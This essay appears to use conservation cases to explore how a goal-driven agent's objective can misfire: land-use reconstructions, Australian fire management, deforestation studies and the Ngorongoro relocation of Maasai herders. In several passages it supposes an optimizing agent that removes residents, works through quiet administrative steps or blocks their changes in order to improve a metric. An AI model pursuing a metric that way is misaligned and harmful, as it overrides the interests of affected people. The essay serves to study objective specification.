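*People have shaped most of terrestrial nature for at least 12,000 years* (Ellis, Gauthier and colleagues, 2021) uses a computer reconstruction of past populations and land use to estimate where people lived at 60 dates since 10,000 BCE. It divides the world's land into hexagons of about 96 square kilometres and classes a hexagon as wild only if it had no people, crops, grazing or towns. By this standard, 72.5% of land was already inhabited 12,000 years ago, including over 90% of temperate and tropical woodland. Only 36.4% of the land now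 in protected areas was wild at that date.

These figures come from a model, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty. They think the model still undercounts early inhabitants, because it leaves nearly half of North America empty, contrary to much other evidence. Their definition also matters a great deal. One resident is enough to stop a hexagon from counting as wild, whereas on the Human Footprint that resident would add about 0.015 points and the hexagon would still count as wilderness. The two maps therefore disagree less about the facts than about whether a very thin population changes anything. (James Watson helped to make both.)

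Ellis and colleagues also tested whether past land use helps to predict where species live today. The link was slight worldwide but stronger within land that conservationists now describe as natural. They conclude that species are now being lost mainly because people are using already inhabited land more intensively, and seldom because they are converting empty land. The correlation can't establish that early inhabitants made these places rich in species, since people may have settled where wildlife was already plentiful. But most of the world's land has no reference state that is both recent and uninhabited. An uninhabited state would have to date from before 10,000 BCE, when the great ice sheets were still melting.

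### When people leave and the fires grow

Australia's deserts offer something close to an experiment. Fletcher, Dressler and colleagues (2021) write in *Indigenous knowledge and the myth of 'wilderness'* that wildfires and a loss of biodiversity followed the removal of Aboriginal people from the central deserts in the 1960s, and that both problems eased when Aboriginal management returned. They add that Aboriginal people regard wild country as sick country because nobody is caring for it. They are arguing against the idea of wilderness and give no measurements, but other researchers have taken some.

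Paltridge, Napangati and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between the presence of people, fire patterns and persistence*, studied the country around Kiwirrkurra, a community of about 150 people in Western Australia. Several of the authors are Pintupi people from Kiwirrkurra, some of whom lived as nomads in the desert until 1984. Pintupi hunters burn spinifex grass to find lizard burrows and help food plants grow. The researchers used satellite images from 1980 to 2020 to map fires in five zones of 1,550 square kilometres each. During those 40 years, people left some zones and returned to others.

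While people lived in the Kiwirrkurra zone, it had 77 fires a year on average, with an average size of 83 hectares. When nobody lived there, it had 14 a year, averaging 1,082 hectares. Two zones that nobody visited had only two or three fires a year, but these averaged about 2,600 hectares in one zone and 4,000 in the other. About 5% of the land burned each year in all five zones, so the hunters didn't reduce the total much, but they broke it into small patches. This left old vegetation, where animals could hide from cats and foxes, close to fresh growth where they could feed.

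A flood then forced everyone out of Kiwirrkurra from March 2001 to August 2002, during a very wet period. Grass grew with nobody there to burn it, and 55% of their zone burned that year. After similar rain in 2010 and 2011, the residents stayed and kept burning. Large wildfires hit the other four zones but not theirs.

The researchers also followed the greater bilby, a threatened burrowing marsupial. In 2000 they found bilbies at nine sites, three in each of three zones. By 2012 bilbies had disappeared from all three sites at Nyinmi, where people had moved out in 2000. In 2020 they were still at four of the other six. Bilbies were more likely to persist where people had been present in the previous five years, and less likely to persist after extensive fires. Nine sites is a small sample, and fire may not be the whole explanation, because the residents also hunt cats and foxes, which prey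 on bilbies. The residents used to dig up bilbies to eat too, so judging them by their hunting alone would have made them look like a threat to the species.

Mongabay's *Indigenous hunters vital to robust food webs in Australia* (2019) describes a similar result for the Martu, another desert people, whom the government moved in the 1950s to make room for a missile test range. Researchers who modelled the desert's food web concluded that the loss of Martu hunters and their fires contributed to local extinctions of mammals. The result comes from a model, but the case has an advantage as evidence because the government, which wanted a missile range, had no reason to choose places where wildlife was already declining.

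*Population collapse of a Gondwanan conifer follows the loss of Indigenous fire* (Bowman, Williamson and colleagues, 2022) compares cypress pines in part of Kakadu National Park, in northern Australia, with those on a nearby Aboriginal estate where people still burn in the traditional way. Young cypress pines die in hot grass fires. The estate had 26.9 living trees per hectare, while Kakadu had 0.9 and no seedlings or saplings. Kakadu also had many dead trunks. Among dead and living trees combined, the larger sizes were about equally common in both places, which suggests that the two forests were once alike. Most Aboriginal people had left that part of the plateau decades before the park existed, so the park did not cause the decline. The comparison covers only one park and one estate, and the researchers chose a tree they knew to be sensitive to fire.

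Restoring the old pattern is difficult. Since 2007 Kakadu's managers have burned early in the dry season to protect unburned patches, but the pines haven't recovered. With fewer trees to shade it out, grass grows thicker and burns hotter, which kills more young trees. On the Aboriginal estate, a programme of burning from aircraft began in 2006, partly to earn carbon credits. None of the 385 young pines that researchers tagged that year was alive in 2019. The residents were still there, but burning to meet a greenhouse gas objective seems to have replaced their way of burning.

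Forest cover, a common measure of recovery, can miss this sort of damage. For nearly 50 years, Aboriginal people in the Wet Tropics, a rainforest region of north-eastern Australia, faced serious barriers to managing the land. *Reimagining the relationship between Gondwanan forests and Aboriginal land management* describes rainforest species spreading into the more open eucalypt country that Aboriginal people had maintained. An agent that scored the valley on forest cover would count a change like that as progress.

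### Hunting, ancient and modern

The best evidence that people reduce what conservationists value comes from animal extinctions. Australia once had many very large animals, but today it has no native land animal heavier than 100 kilograms. According to *The Ecological Separation of Deer and Domestic, Feral and Native Mammals*, several independent lines of evidence indicate that people were the most likely cause of these extinctions, which were complete by about 46,000 years ago. Ellis and colleagues also accept that societies with low-intensity land use caused some extinctions.

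These extinctions may help explain why later burning was so useful. *Pyrodiversity is the coupling of biodiversity and fire regimes in food webs* describes evidence from Australia, Madagascar and the eastern United States that large browsing animals had kept vegetation patchy. After people killed them off, plant material built up and fires became more severe. Much later, Indigenous people were creating a finer patchwork with small fires. If this is right, people helped cause a problem that their descendants kept under control by burning, and removing those descendants would end that control.

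Hunting continues to reduce animal populations in tropical forests. Ana Benítez-López and colleagues combined 176 studies in *The impact of hunting on tropical mammal and bird populations* (2017) and found 83% fewer mammals and 58% fewer birds in hunted areas than in unhunted ones. Hunting pressure was greater where hunters could easily reach towns that buy wild meat, so removing forest residents would not necessarily end it. Still, a park that keeps hunters out probably protects many animals.

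Satellites mostly can't detect the loss of animals to hunting. In 1992 Kent Redford wrote of the "empty forest", which still has its trees but has lost its large animals. The largest comparisons of Indigenous and protected land measure trees, so a forest could score well even if hunters had killed nearly all its large animals.

### Forest loss and the problem of remoteness

Even for trees, a simple comparison of protected and unprotected land can mislead, because governments often put parks where few people want to farm. Madagascar's national parks lie on higher and more remote land than its community forests, according to *The effect of a political crisis on performance of community forests*. A mountain forest several days' walk from a road may survive whatever its legal status. *Effectiveness of Strict vs. Multiple Use Protected Areas* reports that protected areas in Costa Rica reduced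 deforestation, but by much less than a simple comparison suggested.

Researchers use matching to estimate whether a park reduces forest loss. They pair a patch of forest inside the park with one outside that has a similar slope, distance from roads and so on, then compare the losses. In propensity score matching, they use these characteristics to estimate how likely each patch was to fall inside the park, and pair patches with similar probabilities. Matching can only correct for differences that researchers have measured.

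*Reduced deforestation and degradation in Indigenous Lands pan-tropically* (Sze, Carrasco and Childs, 2022) estimated forest loss from 2010 to 2018 across 3.4 million square kilometres of Indigenous lands and 2 million of protected areas. Jocelyne Sze's thesis, *Quantifying conservation outcomes in Indigenous peoples’ lands across the tropics*, describes how areas were matched for comparison and reports that deforestation was 16.8% to 25.9% lower on Indigenous lands. Degradation, the loss of some but not all of a forest's trees, was 9.1% to 18.4% lower.

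The results differ by continent. In the Americas, deforestation was 17% lower on Indigenous lands and 28% lower in protected areas than on comparable unprotected land, Sze reports in an article for The Conversation, *Indigenous lands have less deforestation than state-managed protected areas*. In Asia, both had about 20% less deforestation than unprotected land, according to the University of Sheffield's *Global study reveals that Indigenous lands protect tropical forests from deforestation*. In Africa, protected areas made little difference, and Indigenous lands had less deforestation than protected areas.

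Sze was surprised by the result for the Americas because earlier research in Brazil, Panama and Peru had found better outcomes in Indigenous territories. She suggests that recent government policies, such as President Jair Bolsonaro's encouragement of mining on Indigenous land in Brazil, may explain it. Other work has also found high forest loss on unprotected Indigenous lands in the Americas and Asia. Mongabay's *Indigenous lands hold the world's healthiest forests* (2022) reports that the researchers suspect mining, oil and gas are the cause. They think legal protection combined with Indigenous presence may help keep tropical forests intact.

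BirdLife International's *Indigenous Peoples’ Lands may contribute significantly to global biodiversity conservation* reports newer research on the sites that matter most for threatened species. The research found that, outside protected areas, these sites lose tree cover more slowly if they are on Indigenous lands, though with significant variation.

Good evidence also supports formal protection. *Effects of spatial autocorrelation and sampling design* estimates that deforestation in Colombia's protected areas was 40% lower than at matched sites. In *One-third of global protected land is under intense human pressure* (2018), Kendall Jones and colleagues found that human pressure had risen least in large, strict protected areas. But they measured pressure with the Human Footprint, which counts residents, so a reserve that keeps people out will do well on it almost by definition. Brockington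 and Wilkie's *Protected areas and poverty* (2015) cites contrary findings from a review of 160 protected areas, in which those that improved people's well-being by allowing sustainable use also tended to have better conservation results.

None of these comparisons directly tests removal, because they compare kinds of legal status and people live in many protected areas. Matching can make them even less informative about removal. *Southeast Asian protected areas are effective in conserving forest cover*, for example, matches sites on population density, among other things, which makes the test of park status fairer but leaves out much of the effect of having fewer residents. The studies support the modest conclusion that a forest can do about as well with Indigenous residents who have some control over it as it does under state protection.

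### The 80% claim

Álvaro Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues looked for the source of the claim that Indigenous peoples protect 80% of the world's biodiversity, and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that it had no sound basis. Campaigners, journalists and scientists have often repeated the figure. Indigenous lands cover at least 28.1% of the world's land, according to *Rates of tree cover loss in key biodiversity areas* (Simkins, Donald and colleagues, 2024), so 80% of biodiversity would be a remarkable concentration. Biodiversity includes genes, species and ecosystems, and nobody has a way to add these up and divide the total between territories. A species can also live both inside and outside Indigenous land.

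Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues support Indigenous land rights, and they worried that a false statistic would discredit better evidence. It is also risky to argue that people may stay on their land because they protect 80% of biodiversity, since their claim then looks weaker if somebody finds that the true figure is lower or that a particular community is cutting down trees.

### Sebangau and Kahuzi-Biega

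Sebangau, a peat swamp forest in Indonesian Borneo, became a national park in 2004. Loggers had already cut more than 400 canals through it, which drained the peat. The watchdog Auriga Nusantara estimates that the park lost about 23,000 hectares of forest between 2015 and 2025, some 10,000 more than in the previous decade (Hanung 2026, *Forest, people sacrificed in Sebangau*). In 2024, growers cleared nearly 2,000 hectares of the park and its buffer zone for oil palm.

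Hanung reports that the indigenous Ngaju people have been uprooted from their ancestral homes. One plantation worker inside the park was a newcomer from Java. The head of the park office blames the plantations on unresolved land disputes with local residents, so outsiders are probably not responsible for all the clearing. In July 2025 a government task force seized thousands of hectares of illegal plantations, but in April 2026 trucks were still carrying fruit out of one of them. Sebangau might have lost even more forest without park status, but oil palm growers still had a use for the land after the Ngaju lost their place there.

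After some of the evicted Batwa returned to Kahuzi-Biega in 2018, parts of the forest they reoccupied lost many trees, which makes it hard to claim that Indigenous residents always protect forests. In *Indigenous forest destroyers or guardians?* (2025), Fergus O'Leary Simpson and colleagues describe alliances between some Batwa and more powerful outsiders who wanted charcoal, timber and other resources. Defenders of the Batwa put more of the blame on the outsiders. Satellite images can't settle this dispute because they show when the trees were cleared, but not who ordered the clearing or kept the money.

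The eviction may partly explain the losses after 2018. The Batwa who returned had spent more than forty years without land of their own, and charcoal was one of the few things they could sell. They also had good reason to expect the guards to drive them out again, so it made sense to sell trees right away instead of saving them. Woodhouse, Bedelian and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking entrenched narratives about protected areas and human wellbeing*, reviewed 100 papers and interviewed 25 experts, and found support for the idea that secure land rights help communities conserve. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how the Batwa treated the forest before their eviction, but they do suggest that letting people return without land rights or protection from armed groups may not restore whatever balance existed earlier.

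### What ecology can't settle

Sometimes the answer depends on which species one cares about. *Archaeological and Contemporary Evidence Indicates Low Sea Otter Prevalence* proposes that people on the Pacific coast of North America deliberately kept sea otters away from shellfish beds near their villages for thousands of years. Removing those villagers would have helped the otters and harmed the shellfish, and an agent could not determine from data alone which result to prefer.

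Removing people defeats the goal when they created the valued state. An agent that moved Kiwirrkurra's residents to a city would lower the Human Footprint but might well lose the bilbies. Better ecological knowledge would help prevent this, provided the objective rewards bilbies and not the absence of people. Managers could also choose a different reference state. *Reference state and benchmark concepts for better biodiversity conservation in contemporary ecosystems* describes an "Indigenous Cultural" reference state, which covers the period from the arrival of Indigenous people until colonization. An agent using it would treat the loss of small fires as damage.

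But this protects the residents only while the agent needs them. The agent might learn to light the small fires with drones. Burning from aircraft has so far been a poor substitute for people lighting fires on foot, but better equipment could change that. If drones became good enough, the agent would have no ecological reason to keep the residents.

Where people do reduce what somebody values, better knowledge may not protect them from removal. Suppose ecologists find that grazing does only half the harm managers assumed, so that m, the loss per period in the earlier model, falls from 1 to 0.5. If removal still carries a loss of 60, an agent with γ = 0.99 would now leave the herders alone, because its threshold for removal drops from 100 to 50. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.995, would still remove them, because its threshold is 100. More accurate data could even make removal easier by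 identifying the families whose animals do the most damage.

A large enough value on the herders' presence (v in the same model) would protect them in both cases, because it stays in the objective whatever ecologists learn about their animals. The managers would then have to accept that the valley might have fewer trees with the herders than without them.

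## How have land managers written residents into their goals?

Managers who would accept fewer trees to keep the herders need to write that choice into the objective. Land managers have tried several ways to do this, and small differences in wording matter because a rule may require the presence of residents, only the work they do, or only the scenery their work produced.

### Landscapes that people made

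IUCN sorts protected areas into categories numbered I to VI, with wilderness as category Ib. Category V, the protected landscape or seascape, is for places whose character comes from a long interaction between people and nature, and IUCN's 2008 guidelines call for safeguarding the integrity of that interaction. Britain's farmed national parks, such as the Lake District, are in category V. If the valley were too, removing its residents would count as a failure even if the forest grew well.

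Goals that include residents may let governments call ordinary farmland protected. Harvey Locke and Philip Dearden argued in 2005 that category V and category VI, which allows sustainable use of natural resources, should not count as protected areas because they dilute the protection of wild species. Before the Lake District became a World Heritage site in 2017, the writer George Monbiot similarly objected that the listing would preserve the sheep farming that had stripped the hills of trees. Both objections seem partly fair, because a goal that includes residents will sometimes protect something they do that harms wildlife.

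The Lake District is listed as a cultural landscape, a category the World Heritage Committee introduced in 1992. The category includes landscapes that evolved through use, which the committee calls "relict" if the use has ended and "continuing" if it has not. Continuing landscapes, unlike relict ones, lose their value if their residents leave. In 2001 the committee put the rice terraces of the Philippine Cordilleras on its list of sites in danger, partly because farmers were abandoning them. Kahuzi-Biega was on the same list, but there the committee wanted occupants out of part of the forest.

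Hay meadows depend on farmers, who traditionally mow them late in the summer and use little fertiliser, which lets many wildflowers set seed. If the mowing stops, coarse grasses take over, followed by scrub and trees. The European Union's Habitats Directive (1992) protects lowland and mountain hay meadows, and in November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had failed to stop those in its protected sites from deteriorating. The Society for Ecological Restoration's international standards (2019) also allow restoration projects to use traditional cultural ecosystems as reference states. An agent given a meadow as its reference state would treat the spread of trees as damage.

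But a contractor with a tractor could maintain the meadow's flowers after the last farmer had sold up, much as drones might one day replace the people who burn spinifex. The restoration standards also rate a project's social benefits, including community well-being, but they do so separately from ecological recovery. A project could therefore get the top rating for restoring a meadow even if it rated poorly for how it treated the village.

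### Owners on the board

Australia has tried changing who sets a park's goals. In October 1985 the government returned Uluru and the park around it to their traditional owners, the Anangu, on condition that they lease the land back as a national park for 99 years. The Anangu have a majority on the park's board, and one of their communities, Mutitjulu, is inside the park.

The closure of the climb is the clearest sign that this gives the Anangu some power. They had long asked tourists not to walk up the rock, which is sacred to them. The 2010 management plan listed conditions for closing the climb permanently, one of which was that fewer than 20% of visitors were still climbing. The share fell below that level, the board voted in 2017 to end the climb, and it closed in October 2019.

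Traditional owners also have a majority on the board at Kakadu, but the staff work for a federal agency and the plans need federal approval. In 2019 the agency built a walking track near a sacred site at Gunlom Falls without the permission that local law requires. In 2024 the High Court ruled that the director of national parks could be prosecuted. Seats on a board are useful, but they don't guarantee that an agency will follow the board's wishes.

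### The 30% target

In late 2022, governments adopted a global biodiversity agreement whose Target 3 is to conserve at least 30% of the world's land and inland waters, and at least 30% of its seas, by 2030. The text recognises "indigenous and traditional territories, where applicable", permits sustainable use consistent with conservation, and calls for respect for the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities, including over their traditional territories.

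As a specification, this is much better than one that leaves people out. However, the main indicator for Target 3 is the percentage of area covered by protected areas and other conservation measures. A government that evicts a village to create a park gets the same credit for area as one that recognises the village's own forest reserve. The rights are in the sentence but not in the number, and officials with a 2030 deadline will probably pay more attention to the number. (The second government may even find it easier to reach 30%, since it doesn't have to fight anyone for the land.)

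### Limits of acceptable change

In the 1970s, planners at the United States Forest Service tried to work out how many visitors a wilderness could take. They borrowed the idea of carrying capacity from livestock management, where it means the number of animals a pasture can feed. The attempt largely failed because damage depends heavily on where people go and what they do. The first few parties to camp on a piece of ground do most of the harm to its plants, and one careless group can do more damage than ten careful ones.

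In 1985 George Stankey and colleagues proposed an alternative in *The Limits of Acceptable Change (LAC) System for Wilderness Planning*. They assumed that any use changes a place, and asked how much change was acceptable. Their method has nine steps, which managers could adapt to the valley as follows:

1. List what people value about the area and what worries them. The herders might name summer pasture, and the towns downstream clean water.
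2. Define classes of land with different aims, such as quiet forest and working pasture.
3. Choose indicators that someone can measure, such as the percentage of bare soil.
4. Measure the present condition of each indicator.
5. Set a standard for each indicator in each class, which is the limit of acceptable change.
6. Draw alternative maps that assign land to the classes.
7. Work out what managers would have to do under each map.
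8. Compare the costs and benefits, and choose one.
9. Carry out the plan and keep monitoring. If conditions get worse than a standard allows, do something about it.

The Forest Service first used the method in the Bob Marshall Wilderness in Montana, where officials worked through the steps with a group of local people, outfitters and conservationists.

Like the target of "good" status in European water law, a limit gives an agent a point at which to stop. Suppose the standard for pasture is at most 10% bare soil. If x is the actual percentage, the agent loses

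w × max(0, x − 10)

where w is the weight on that indicator. If x is 8, the loss is zero. Removing the herders might reduce x to 3, but this would gain the agent nothing. If the agent instead lost w for every percentage point of bare soil, removing them would gain it 5w.

This protection doesn't rule out eviction when x is above 10. If a drought pushes x to 14, the agent loses 4w and has a reason to act. It might rest some pastures or pay for fodder, but evicting everyone would also bring x below 10. The choice between these is made in steps 7 and 8, so the herders need a say there as well as in setting the standard. Setting the limit at 0% would bring back a pristine-state goal.

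Stankey and colleagues designed the method for visitors, so applying it to residents is an inference. The first campers at a site do the most damage, so managers often confine camping to a few worn sites. This is sensible and bothers hardly anybody, but the same reasoning would crowd 1,200 herders into five squares.

### What Ngorongoro's founders promised

The Ngorongoro Conservation Area in northern Tanzania is the most ambitious attempt to make herders part of the goal of a famous wildlife area, but the attempt is now in serious trouble. The area covers more than 8,000 square kilometres, and over a million wildebeest migrate through it.

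The Ngorongoro area exists because British officials in the 1950s wanted to evict the Maasai, who are cattle herders, from the Serengeti plains to the west. Tundu Lissu, a lawyer who later led Tanzania's main opposition party, describes the eviction in *Policy and Legal Issues on Wildlife Management in Tanzania's Pastoral Lands* (2000), using official papers and interviews. In 1958 twelve Maasai elders signed away their people's claim to the Serengeti. In return the government promised that they could "follow or modify their traditional way of life" in Ngorongoro, although it would strictly control hunting. One signatory told Lissu that the alternative was forcible eviction. Around 1,000 people had to leave, with nearly 50,000 animals.

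In August 1959 the governor told the Maasai that if the interests of game animals and of the inhabitants ever conflicted, "those of the latter must take precedence". This was a clear objective because it set a priority between the two interests.

The Government of Tanganyika's *Ngorongoro Conservation Area Ordinance* (1959) gave the new Authority the duty of "conservation and development of the natural resources" of the area. The ordinance didn't list the residents' interests as a purpose, although people often say it did. It did protect "any members of the Masai tribe" from rules restricting entry and residence. But a separate section let the Authority restrict settlement in any part of the area, except on land held under formal titles, which the Maasai mostly lacked.

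Residents' interests appear in a later version, the Government of Tanzania's *Ngorongoro Conservation Area Act* (1959) as it stood in 2002. It gives the Authority several functions, including to conserve natural resources, to promote tourism, and to "safeguard and promote the interests of Masai citizens" engaged in cattle ranching and the dairy industry. The Act does not rank these functions, so the governor's rule about precedence is missing. An exemption for any category of people the minister names replaces the one for the Maasai, and a minister could presumably withdraw it.

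The wording about ranching and dairying is odd, since most residents were herders who moved with the seasons. Lissu took it as a sign that officials saw this way of life as backward and wanted to replace it, though he found general agreement that the clause covered herders. The clause left out the Sonjo, Hadza and Datoga, who also live in the area.

Residents also lost their place in the Authority, which interpreted the goal. The first Authority included four Maasai elders but broke down within about a year. Its 1961 replacement had one Maasai member, and from 1962 until 1981 there were none. In 1975 an amendment banned all cultivation, and around the same time the authorities evicted four settlements from the floor of the main crater. By the 1990s about half of the Maasai households had too few animals to live on, while the Authority took in over $10 million a year from gate fees. In the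 three years before a Danish study in 1995, the Authority built little for residents beyond three grain stores, a school, a dispensary, a cattle dip that no longer worked and two water systems, one defunct and the other unfinished.

### The case for moving people

In December 2024, after mass protests, President Samia Suluhu Hassan set up two commissions, one on land disputes and the other on a relocation programme that had begun in 2022. They reported to her on 12 March 2026. The land commission concluded that people and livestock could no longer share Ngorongoro with wildlife, according to The Chanzo's *Ngorongoro’s Mixed Land Use Model ‘No Longer Sustainable,’ Presidential Commission Finds*.

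The commission's main argument is that the numbers of people and livestock are growing too large for the area. About 8,000 people lived there in 1959 and 117,930 in 2022, and the commission expects 276,651 by 2050. Livestock rose from 261,723 in 1960 to 715,466 in 2022, when the commission estimated that they needed 56% of the land. It projects that by 2050 the livestock alone would need 104%. It also counted 77 people killed by wild animals in about ten years.

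A promise made to 8,000 people is much harder to keep for more than 100,000, and nobody in 1959 seems to have said whether it covered population growth. But the commission's projection of 276,651 people by 2050 is shaky. Its stated growth rate of 3.6% a year would produce about 317,000, and its critics put the rate nearer 1.6%, which would produce about 184,000. That is still more than 50% above the 2022 population, so growth is a real problem even at the critics' rate.

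The calculation of land per animal uses the carrying-capacity approach that the Forest Service stopped applying to campers. Michael Brown, a consultant quoted in REDD-Monitor's *Why is the World Heritage Committee failing to uphold Indigenous Peoples’ rights*, objects that in dry rangelands rainfall affects the vegetation more than grazing does, and droughts keep herds well below any theoretical capacity. His objection applies better to the plains, which get as little as 400 millimetres of rain a year, than to the highlands, which get around 1,700, according to Lissu.

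The herds have also grown much more slowly than the population. By the commission's figures, there were about 33 animals per resident around 1960 and six in 2022. This decline makes it difficult to attribute the herds' growth to greed.

The wildlife declines that the commission reported in the main crater are poor evidence for removing people from everywhere else, because the authorities removed the Maasai settlements from the crater half a century ago. The commission found that oryx, eland and gerenuk had vanished from the crater and that Thomson's gazelle had fallen from 5,000 in 1965 to 1,500 in 2019. It blamed human activity and climate change. Patricia Moehlman and colleagues studied decades of counts there in *Long-term historical and projected herbivore population dynamics in Ngorongoro crater, Tanzania* (2020). After the herders left and their grazing and grass fires stopped, buffalo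 increased while wildebeest and gazelles declined. Taller, coarser grass suits buffalo and is poor food for the smaller animals. Rainfall and disease also affected the numbers, so removal may not be the main cause.

IUCN's *2020 Conservation Outlook* rated the area "good with some concerns" and found that its World Heritage values were being maintained, but in 2025 IUCN downgraded it to "significant concern". Tourism Update's *IUCN flags concern about Mount Kenya, Ngorongoro* lists environmental degradation, unsustainable human activity and climate among the reasons.

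Human activity includes tourism, and annual visitors rose from 592,498 in 2015 to about 884,000 in early 2025, while revenue nearly quadrupled. IPLP, a law programme at the University of Arizona, had sent the commissions its *Global Insights on Conservation, Pastoralism and Sustainable Land Stewardship* (2025), which recommended joint management with the Maasai. It later criticised the land commission for leaving the effects of tourism out of its analysis and for relying on a disputed 2019 government report. It also said that the same official served as secretary to both inquiries. So planners applied a carrying capacity to the residents and apparently set no limit on visitors, even though the idea of limits of acceptable change was designed only for visitors.

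### Violence in Loliondo

Loliondo, just north of the conservation area, shows what residents fear. Maasai lived and grazed cattle there in a hunting area of about 4,000 square kilometres. In June 2022 the government began turning about 1,500 square kilometres of it into a game reserve, now called Pololeti, where living and grazing would be banned. On 10 June security forces confronted Maasai who were trying to protect the land. *UN experts warn of escalating violence amidst plans to forcibly evict Maasai* (2022) cites reports that the security forces used live ammunition and tear gas and injured about 30 people. A police officer died, and the government said an arrow had killed him.

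The land commission heard from communities still protesting their exclusion from the decision. It also found that the government had broken the wildlife law when it later transferred the reserve to the Ngorongoro authority. Yet it recommended only that the reserve go back to its previous managers, not to the herders.

### Empty houses at Msomera

In Ngorongoro, the government has relied on what it calls voluntary relocation. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a plan to move over 82,000 people to Msomera, a village about 600 kilometres away. The idea dates back to at least the early 1990s, when the ruling party's general secretary wrote in a letter quoted by Lissu that herders should be persuaded to leave, without force, and that better services elsewhere would encourage them.

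The government did build services at Msomera, including schools, clinics, roads and piped water. Meanwhile services in Ngorongoro got worse. In 2022 the authorities downgraded the area's only full hospital, which had 110 beds, to a dispensary, according to Human Rights Watch. Residents told the relocation commission that development money had gone elsewhere, that villages had lost their official status, and that local people could no longer get jobs in the tourist lodges. This is close to the valley agent's quieter methods, in which each step looks like ordinary administration. (Whether a family that leaves after its hospital closes has really consented is a separate problem.)

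The relocation of Ngorongoro residents didn't work. The Chanzo's *Only 7% of Ngorongoro Residents Have Relocated, Commission Tells President Samia* (2026) reports that 1,678 of about 23,000 households had moved. The commission blamed poor planning and a lack of genuine participation. Officials had hardly involved the elders, whose opinion carries great weight. The government had allocated 212 billion shillings, and 1,559 houses at Msomera were empty, though Mbashiru's *Ngorongoro relocation flaws exposed as Samia vows action* says only that many were.

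The houses were poorly suited to Maasai families. Each wife in a Maasai homestead builds and runs her own house, but under the second phase of the programme, a man with three wives received one house and one payment. Down To Earth's *Maasai displacement fears grow as Tanzania moves to reshape Ngorongoro* describes a three-bedroom house intended for a family of 18. The old man of the family stayed there for a few nights, and bats moved in after he left. The relocation had also begun to displace people already living in Msomera, who complained that officials had given their land to the newcomers. However, the commission found that people who moved had better housing and access to services, and some were growing and selling maize and beans.

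The programme's purpose is also unclear from the numbers. The households that left took 4,593 animals with them, fewer than three per household, whereas the average in Ngorongoro was about 31. The programme moved 7% of the households but, if the land commission's total of 715,466 animals is right, under 1% of the livestock. (The Chanzo's report on relocation gives the total as 71,546, which appears to be missing a digit.) Families may have sold their animals or left them with relatives, but the low number is also what one would expect if the people with least to lose went first. If grazing is the main problem, the programme has been a very poor way of reducing it.

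### Three positions after the commissions

Both commissions wanted relocation to continue. The relocation commission recommended giving families cash to build their own homes, involving the elders, and keeping up services for those who stayed. It also wanted the law to recognise all four ethnic groups. The land commission recommended moving all "non-conservation activities" out of the area. That would apparently include herding, which the Act requires the Authority to support. The commission also recommended giving every resident a certificate of residence, so it is unclear whether people could stay without their cattle.

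President Samia accepted that the government had made mistakes, but attributed them to how it had carried out a well-intended policy. She promised corrections but said that relocation would continue. She called Ngorongoro "our diamond" and also mentioned its valuable minerals, which is unlikely to have reassured people who suspected other motives.

The Maasai International Solidarity Alliance, which campaigns for Maasai rights, rejected both Ngorongoro commission reports within a week. Its main complaint, according to The Chanzo's *Maasai Advocacy Group Rejects Ngorongoro Commission Reports, Vows to Resist Relocation*, is that the commissions' terms of reference covered how to relocate people successfully but not whether to relocate them. The alliance opposes any relocation and wants Indigenous people to manage the area. Some families chose to leave, so it doesn't speak for every resident.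 But more than 40,000 people protested in August 2024, and in Mwananchi's *Ndoinyo ataja kitakachomaliza changamoto Ngorongoro*, the area's member of parliament, Yannick Ndoinyo, also says that many residents do not want to leave. Odero Odero, a Tanzanian rights trainer interviewed in CIVICUS Lens' *The government should recognise the Maasai as conservationists rather than a threat* (2026), says the community is divided and some people accept payment to support the move.

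On 17 April 2026, eight UN human rights experts called on Tanzania's government to publish the commissions' reports "without delay" (Witness Radio, *UN Experts Put Tanzanian Government on Notice*). They also asked it to honour its assurances to the Maasai, which they date to 1951 (quoted in allAfrica, *Maasai Protest UNESCO's Complicity in their Eviction for 'Conservation'*). The government had still not published the reports when the World Heritage Committee met in Busan, South Korea, in July.

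The World Heritage Committee's decision on Ngorongoro took a middle position. According to ATC News' *Ngorongoro ends up on the agenda of the UNESCO World Heritage Meeting* (2026), the draft decision described multiple land use as central to the site's management since its listing and said that abandoning it would be a major change. The draft called for a human rights-based approach and consultation with everyone affected, including opponents of relocation, and asked Tanzania for the full reports. In a letter printed in REDD-Monitor's *The World Heritage Committee must oppose the eviction of Indigenous Maasai* (2026), the Maasai alliance objected that the right to be consulted is weaker than the right to refuse. The alliance also complained that the draft had dropped earlier concerns about tourism, and it reports that the committee adopted the decision without discussion. By September the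 UN's committee on racial discrimination had gone further and called on Tanzania to halt forced evictions, The Standard reported.

The World Heritage listing does little for the residents. Ngorongoro joined the list in 1979 for its landscape and wildlife. In 2010 the committee added a cultural reason, the area's fossils, tools and footprints of early humans. The committee could in principle have listed Ngorongoro as a continuing cultural landscape, and the herders' departure would then have counted as damage to the site.

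### Residents who may not change

A goal that includes residents can still restrict how they live. UNESCO's definition of a continuing landscape refers to a traditional way of life, and IUCN's guidance on category V refers to traditional management practices. If the goal includes herders as they lived in 1959, then a metal roof or a motorbike is a departure from it, just as a road is a departure from the goal of preserving a wilderness. The manager then has a reason to keep the residents from changing how they live.

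Manu National Park in Peru comes close to this. The Matsigenka who live there may hunt and farm for their own needs, but the park authorities don't let them use guns or sell timber. Research on hunting in the park supports the gun ban, because it suggests that shotguns would empty the forest of large monkeys over a much wider area than bows do. But the residents have to choose between staying in their homes and having things that other Peruvians take for granted, especially if officials apply the same reasoning to schools or cash incomes.

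The demand that residents keep living traditionally can also become a reason to evict them. Britain created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, in what is now Botswana, in 1961, partly so that the San could keep hunting and gathering there. By the 1980s many of them kept goats and lived near a borehole, and officials argued that people who lived like this no longer belonged in a game reserve.

Ngorongoro's residents have faced pressure both to keep their way of life and to change it. The ban on cultivation kept them dependent on herds that could no longer feed them, even though the 1958 promise had allowed them to "modify" their way of life. The official language about ranching and dairying implied that herding itself was out of date.

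In the earlier model, this makes v conditional. Suppose the agent loses m = 1 per month by living with the herders and receives v = 1 per month for their presence, but only while they live traditionally. As long as they do, it gains nothing by removing them. If they start putting up metal roofs, v drops to zero, and an agent with γ = 0.99 would accept a loss of up to 100 to remove them. Before that happens, it has an incentive to refuse permission for the roofs, as in the sushi problem.

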